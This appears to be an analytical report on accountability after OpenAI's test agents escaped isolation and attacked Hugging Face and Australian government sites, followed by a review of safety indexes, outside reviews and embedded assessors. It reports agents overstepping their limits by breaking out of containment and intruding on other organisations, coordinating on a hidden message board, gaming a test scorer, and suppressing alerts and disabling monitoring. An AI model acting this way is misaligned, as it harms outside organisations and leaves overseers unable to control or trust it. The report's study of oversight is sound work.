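- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
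- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- 19–20 July: another alarm led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, a research model that it had never planned to release.
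- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research published a separate one.
- 16 November: California sued.

OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it had made the connection, but it took a week to notice what its agents had done. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's slightly different published version, its own alarm started the inquiry, and the two companies then found they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. In both versions, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for more than two days before anyone at OpenAI knew.

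### Who owned the risk?

Bovens's test first requires an identifiable actor. The company is easy to identify, but the individuals are not. OpenAI attributes the advice of 27 June to "on-call response staff", and says the tests "resumed" on 7 July but does not identify who approved this.

The decision to resume can reasonably be defended. Staff had found a specific hole, closed it and reported it to the software's maker, and the agents then got out by a route that nobody knew about. But the agents had just taken control of a system that was supposed to contain them, and somebody needed to ask why they were trying to do that, as well as closing the hole they had used.

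The people who might have asked that question didn't have all the evidence. One team had seen the message board in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July failure did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. This is an example of the problem of many hands, since the group that had the warning was not the group with the authority to act on it.

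OpenAI now plans to clarify who makes which decisions when a model misbehaves, including who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It will also specify which teams must take part in the response. These changes are sensible, and they suggest that the staff on call in June may not have known who could order a stop. Thompson's argument about responsibility for organisational design applies here. Even if every engineer behaved reasonably, someone should have made sure that a warning from one team reached the others, and OpenAI has not identified that person.

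Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. Someone decided which tests to monitor, and OpenAI hasn't explained how they chose.

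### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI's 37-page technical report gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute but covers the human decisions briefly. In it, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep some of an expert's work confidential. OpenAI also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee are part of the process that reviewed the investigation and the planned changes. OpenAI did not publish what either group concluded.

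METR and Redwood had more independence but a narrower task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. They could read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning that companies usually keep private.

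They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting a cheat. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. These findings are valuable to anyone training safer models, and OpenAI could not easily have asked the public to take its word for them.

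The investigators could not examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Under their agreement with the company, they were not to assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or whether its planned changes would work (Greenblatt, 2026). They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Redwood Research's version of the report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but Greenblatt writes that virtually all the data came from 7–13 July. The data therefore almost entirely excluded the warnings in May, the advice of 27 June, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

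None of this means the investigators were too friendly to OpenAI. METR and Redwood took no payment from the company, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report. Three people could not have audited a whole company in six days, and a wider inquiry might have taken months. But when a company chooses both the subject and the dates, even honest investigators may never examine the company's most awkward decision. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a stronger arrangement in July, under which companies would log all such incidents and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

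### Did the foundation use its powers?

The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions. In their September assessment, the lawyers at Not For Private Gain called the breach the most significant test so far of the arrangements the attorneys general had negotiated. They thought OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided it, and cited the advice of 27 June, the quick return to testing and an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

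They could not establish whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee the investigation but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. If the committee was told, the public should know what it asked for; otherwise, it had no opportunity to use its powers.

The lawyers also questioned whether OpenAI had considered only its mission, as the 2025 agreement requires on safety matters. That rule binds the company's directors. If an on-call employee decided that a test could continue, and no director heard about it, OpenAI could have made the same mistake without breaking the rule. The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped much either, because the main model was not due for release.

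OpenAI's written policies had a similar gap. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which leaves out most internal models. The lawyers have doubts about how committed OpenAI remains to promises that appear only in the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had also promised to review that document at least once a year, and by September it had gone 17 months without an update.

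The lawyers are not neutral, since they had called the restructuring a major loss for the public. They also worked from public documents, so they partly inferred that the foundation may be doing too little from what those documents leave out. OpenAI could easily provide the missing information. The lawyers asked it to disclose what the SSC knew, when it knew it and which staff it had to help it in its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October.

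The foundation is not known to have replied to these questions. Paul Christiano's appointment in September may improve the committee's oversight of future incidents, but it doesn't reveal what the committee did in June and July.

### The delay in the Australian case

OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government websites, in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The main issue is how long OpenAI took to tell the government. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges the agents obtained non-public data from the websites in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. California also alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, though its opening summary doesn't name a country.

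In a delay of this kind, the time before a company notices the incident reflects a failure of monitoring, and each day after that is somebody's decision. Almost all the delay in the Hugging Face case came before the incident was noticed. To judge the Australian case in the same way, a government would need to know when OpenAI's staff first saw evidence of the access, and most of the records that could show this belong to OpenAI.

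Late notice weakens accountability because a government can't question a company about an incident it doesn't know about. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems, announced it and reported it to the police. A person whose records are in a health database can't do any of that. They depend on the government to tell them about an incident, and the government may depend on the company to report it.

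The problem extends beyond Australia and OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is a better rule than waiting until the company fully understands an incident. It would have been especially useful in May, when OpenAI's staff had seen the message board but not understood its importance.

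### California's lawsuit

State governments have pressed OpenAI harder than anyone else has. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July, when the company was only testing it internally. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He then served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

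California's suit is the first by a state over the attacks. It makes two claims, both under general laws that long predate advanced AI:

- Unfair competition: California forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- Public nuisance: this covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

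These claims let the state sue the company as a whole, so the state doesn't have to show who gave the advice on 27 June or who restarted the tests. This avoids the problem of many hands but doesn't solve it, because OpenAI could lose without the public learning which manager was responsible. The state may, however, obtain internal documents during the case.

According to California Attorney General Bonta's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many affected anyone else's systems.

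The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' past work after the breach. A high count could therefore reflect dangerous testing, a careful search or both. Bonta's office suspects that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth before safety. The best public evidence for this may be that when two employees warned about poor monitoring, executives cited the release schedule in reply. OpenAI later decided to pause training and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against the accusation, at least as a description of the company since July. But it made those decisions after a public scandal, so they don't show how it weighed speed against safety before then.

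California also complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI withheld the account it owed to the one body that had formally demanded it, while publishing a long report on subjects of its own choosing. OpenAI disputes this, and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. A judge should be able to settle much of this disagreement by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI sent.

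Pusateri's main answer was that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying misbehaving agents. He is right that the problem is widespread. CyberScoop notes that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But how widespread the problem is doesn't answer the more specific charge that OpenAI carried on after its own staff had seen signs of trouble. The independent report doesn't cover that charge because OpenAI had excluded the subject.

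California wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the foundation and the company would owe $400,000 between them, which is very little for a company of this size. The total would be much higher if the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading promise. The testing order could still matter more than the money, because a judge could enforce it the next time OpenAI wanted to resume a test.

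OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem, so the court has nothing left to stop. But according to the Associated Press, the state cites OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California sued OpenAI despite having a financial reason to be cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A judge is less exposed to this financial pressure than an elected official such as the attorney general, who can still decide to settle.

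No court has yet ruled on either claim. Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Consequences for the company and its people

The breach has already had consequences for OpenAI, which shut down the model that did most of the damage and paused other training. The company imposed these measures itself, though public pressure may have influenced how extensive they were.

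An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation of the breach in September. Neither investigation is known to have led to a penalty yet.

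No one at OpenAI is publicly known to have faced a sanction for the decisions before the attack. Johannes Heidecke's departure can't have been a punishment for the breach, because it became public the day before. California's complaint names the foundation and the company but no executive, though it includes 100 unnamed defendants whom the state could identify later. Florida named Sam Altman in a suit earlier in the year, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, but that case is about ChatGPT's alleged harms to its users.

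Two people who worked on the investigation, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs in the October dismissals. OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them, but its staff can see that two people who helped explain the breach are gone, and may not know of anyone who faced consequences for allowing it.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had similar incidents but so far has not faced a similar lawsuit. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents dated back to April, so Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to disclose its earliest case. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

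In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted hacking tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved staff to security work and published a Risk Report that month with a worse risk rating than before.

The two cases differ mainly in what happened. According to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic's and Meta's models gained access to other organisations after people accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation. OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation, hundreds of them coordinated an attack, and they continued after staff had seen warning signs. The lawyers considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in its scope, sophistication and impact.

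Accidental access can still cause harm, and it raises the question of who is responsible. ITPro reports that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a contractor sets up a test badly, the contractor made the mistake, but the AI company chose the contractor and supplied a model that could do damage. Their agreement should specify who checks that the test environment is isolated before the test begins and who can stop the test.

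The rules explain less of the difference. Both companies operate in California under the same state laws. Anthropic's own policy required regular Risk Reports, so it had to publish some assessment. OpenAI's disclosure rules allowed it to say less about a model it never released, but it published a detailed account anyway and gave outsiders unusual access to the agents' reasoning, which Greenblatt called an excellent precedent.

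Anthropic deserves some credit too for worsening its own rating, because doing so gave critics and competitors something to quote. But Anthropic's staff set the rating, and no outsider could make them change it. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both companies. Only the case against OpenAI has reached a court.

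## How can outsiders check what the companies say?

Outsiders can rate what an AI company publishes, review some of its unpublished evidence, or work inside the company for a few weeks or months. Closer access lets them verify more but also makes them more dependent on the company's permission.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. It used public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

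The governance and accountability domain has four indicators:

- Legal structure: whether anything binding lets the company put safety before profit.
- Openness about whistleblowing: how much of the company's policy outsiders can read.
- Quality of the whistleblowing policy: the institute scores it from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether someone must acknowledge a report within seven days.
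- Track record: how the company has treated employees who raised concerns.

The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. On their scale, a B means defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, a D means vague roles and few ways to report a problem, and an F means no credible arrangements.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
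|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

The index's text also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C+, so small differences between letter grades mean little. Larger gaps are more informative. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

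Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so readers can learn little from the grade about who can stop a launch. The index covers this mostly under safety frameworks. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). According to the index, it is also unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

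The institute that runs the index has its own agenda. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These two indicators probably have little effect on the ranking, but a company could fairly object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute.

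### Counting what companies disclose

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index relies less on expert judgement. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a developer discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and award a point for each yes. Developers averaged 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14.

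Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers for reports, and some disclosed facts they had never published. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which probably explains part of the fall.

Anyone can check whether a company earned a point in Stanford's index by looking for the disclosed fact, whereas the Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. But Stanford's index measures openness, not whether a company makes good decisions. A developer that published a full account of a reckless launch could score higher than one that held back a dangerous model without saying so.

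In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to companies' promises. Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration drew up in 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and gave companies credit only for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged about 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

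The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Most of those 11 probably had protections that they didn't describe publicly, since model weights are among their most valuable files, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

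### Why a good score may not mean good practice

The *AI Safety Index* has the same problem with missing information, because it gives no points for a whistleblowing policy when no information about it is available. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but hasn't published the policy, and it scored 0.5 out of 10. Google hasn't published a full policy either, but it described one in its survey answers and scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic. A company could therefore raise its score by answering the survey, without changing anything for its staff.

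A company with a reasonable score can also behave badly. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or criticise Meta, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The experts knew about the case from press reports and took it into account in Meta's governance grade, but they can do this only for conduct that has become public.

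The index's ranking of OpenAI shows how much the public record can omit. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. It had stopped collecting evidence a few days after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, but it couldn't have known about the board because it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are true.

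The index did identify a related weakness. OpenAI said in the survey that outside safety tests finished only after staff had begun using the model widely, and the index recommended assessing the risks of internal use before that point. Public documents and a questionnaire showed that the safeguards came late, but did not reveal that agents were already misbehaving.

Rating organisations can also obtain facts that companies haven't volunteered. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests. The summary in the model card didn't mention these changes. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeded the company's own limit for release. These answers don't prove that anyone was in danger, but they give journalists and regulators specific questions to ask.

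### What METR changed in the gpt-oss tests

A reviewer who sees unpublished evidence can improve a company's tests before a release. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone could download and modify. OpenAI would not be able to take back the copies if the model proved dangerous, so its staff first tried to make it as dangerous as possible. They trained it further on biology and hacking tasks to see whether a malicious user could push it past the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

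OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review this method. METR read a draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on an older model, and then met OpenAI's researchers. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

Several requests concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' level on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought the ProtocolQA result might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High risk, and it asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable. An older version had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI ran all the models again on a corrected version. OpenAI also added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data, to give the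 modified model better practice at finding errors.

OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one urgent request as only partly met. That request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen them.

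OpenAI had the last word throughout the review:

1. It set the scope. Recommendations had to concern better tests for catastrophic risks, and staff had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.
2. It decided which recommendations to adopt, and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others.
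3. It approved METR's published account. A nondisclosure agreement required this, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the final one.

METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions, but the deleted passage was about OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, which was METR's main remaining concern. METR could question OpenAI and judge its answers, as Bovens's test requires of a forum, but couldn't impose consequences for a poor answer. The review improved the tests, but OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model.

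Other outside tests give reviewers more freedom. OpenAI describes its independent laboratory evaluations as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to study questions such as whether a model deceives people. But in the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what goes into a system card. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards.

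### Reading what the public can't

METR had broader evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a similar process for part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions about the report.

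If a company blacks out a paragraph, readers can't tell whether it contained a trade secret or an embarrassing test result, and neither can anyone who rates the company from public documents. A reviewer who has read the paragraph can tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion without revealing any trade secret.

Anthropic's current policy requires this kind of outside review for a risk report if the company's models have crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report is significantly redacted, according to the Future of Life Institute. The reviewer must assess the analysis, state any disagreements and consider whether each redaction is justified. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions are significant, so nobody outside Anthropic's structure can trigger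 a review on that ground.

A reviewer who relies on documents and staff's answers can miss what nobody mentions. For example, METR can ask Anthropic's staff to explain a failed test only if it knows the test took place. Embedded assessors are supposed to reduce this problem by looking for information themselves.

### Four groups inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded assessors with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups followed on 16 November, the day California sued the company. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, as ITPro reports. thezvi quotes the terms at length, and the four groups have quite different jobs:

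- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's claims are that training did not encourage this, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, training records and alerts. The two sides have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors.
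- Transluce will spend six weeks on the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main training. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how the results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor training and correct faults. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

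Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what happens when the assessor and the company disagree. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

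Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish a claim based only on what an employee says. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weekends, Apollo must find independent evidence, such as the monitor's logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses to provide the statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

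This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also gives Apollo some leverage, because a published refusal would make OpenAI look bad. But if the logs are among the records OpenAI withholds, the public may learn only that there was something Apollo couldn't establish. Apollo can publicise a dispute, but it can't compel OpenAI to produce the evidence.

The terms also limit whom the assessors can meet. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries an NPR report, reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would therefore have to let the company know before discussing it with Apollo.

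Publication rights differ too. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

### Is this employee-level access?

Three of the people OpenAI dismissed in October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access, and that he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment. Korbak and Balesni both have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

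In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The agreed assessment covers one training run, but METR had also asked to study internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

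Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Someone who reads only finished documents might learn that a team approved a test but miss messages from the night before showing that two members thought it was inadequate.

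OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can use the process for formal statements to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

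Some of the limits are reasonable, because Slack contains personal matters, legal advice and designs unrelated to the assessment, and OpenAI is defending several lawsuits. Assessors could still learn a lot by searching only the channels of the teams under review, with personal and legal messages removed. The approved list of employees is harder to defend, because OpenAI could protect its secrets by restricting what employees may discuss, without choosing who speaks to the assessors.

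thezvi makes the objection that matters most for accountability: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo can find out whether a model tried to deceive its users, and Transluce can find out whether a test is any good. Neither has the task of finding out whether managers ignored a bad result or whether the SAG received the evidence it was supposed to receive. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had the same gap. Transluce's possible second visit would come closest to filling it, because it would cover how test results affect releases.

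Nathan Calvin of Encode considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but thinks the four agreements are a reasonable first step. This seems fair, since no law forced OpenAI to admit these groups and METR may well find failures that the company's own monitors missed. The programme will deserve less credit if OpenAI is still offering the same terms in a year.

Mother Jones is harsher, arguing that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its tone with some caution. But it also points out that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they admit that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Better terms would not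 solve this problem. Assessors with access to a whole training run will have far more to read, so they will need time and staff as well as permission.

### How Anthropic's arrangement compares

METR can't see model architectures at Anthropic, but its access is still closer to what both companies promised than Transluce's access at OpenAI, which is limited to pre-approved models and researchers. METR can also draw on its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, while each of OpenAI's assessors works on a separate technical question.

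OpenAI's programme has advantages too. Four groups with different skills are less likely to miss a problem than one group is, and Apollo's published terms let readers judge its independence. If METR made a mistake at Anthropic, a second assessor might catch it. If METR's relationship with either company broke down, that company would lose a reviewer with years of experience that few other organisations have.

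The outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI share a weakness, because each company invited its own assessors and agreed the terms with them. An assessor that published a damaging report might have to negotiate much longer for its next agreement.

### The trouble with choosing your own auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one that is likely to be lenient, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. When the evidence supports two reasonable conclusions, even an honest auditor may prefer the one that keeps the client.

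According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI resembles contract work. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should treat those findings more like a consultant's report than an audit.

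Payments offered by OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of their outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute index. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for their investigation, but even unpaid groups depend on the companies for access. A group that studies the newest models can't do its work without seeing them, so losing access could damage it as much as losing a contract.

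The accounting profession went through a scandal over this conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. It collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect auditors.

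The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

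AI companies could adopt several of these remedies without waiting for a law:

- Selection: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or an outside body, could choose the assessors instead of the managers they assess.
- Payment: companies could pay into a common fund that hires assessors at fixed rates.
- Access: an agreement could guarantee access for two or three years, so that a company couldn't end it after a critical report.
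- Other business: an assessor could agree not to sell the company other services, or sell itself to the company, for some years afterwards.
- Repeat checks: a second group could reproduce a sample of the first group's results.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. An inspector can measure smoke from a chimney against a legal number, but no agreed number shows whether a model is safe, and OpenAI would not tell METR its own thresholds. Random assignment also requires a large pool of competent auditors, and very few groups can assess a frontier training run. Every repeat check exposes sensitive material to more people. Companies could begin with how auditors are selected and what access they get, since neither depends on measuring safety precisely. Even where a law requires an independent audit, as Illinois's new AI law does, someone has to decide who chooses the auditor.

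Internal audit can't replace these checks for the public, because its reports go to the company's own directors. The outside methods differ in what they can show:

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counting disclosures, as in Stanford's index and the study of White House commitments | Which facts and policies a company has published | Whether unpublished practice is good or bad |
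| Expert grades, as in the *AI Safety Index* | How companies' known policies and conduct compare, and which protections seem to be missing | Whether the companies' statements are true, or what has happened since the evidence was collected |
| Review with limited access, as in METR's gpt-oss review | Whether the methods and evidence the company shared are sound | Whether the company left out something important, or whether a release outside the reviewer's scope is wise |
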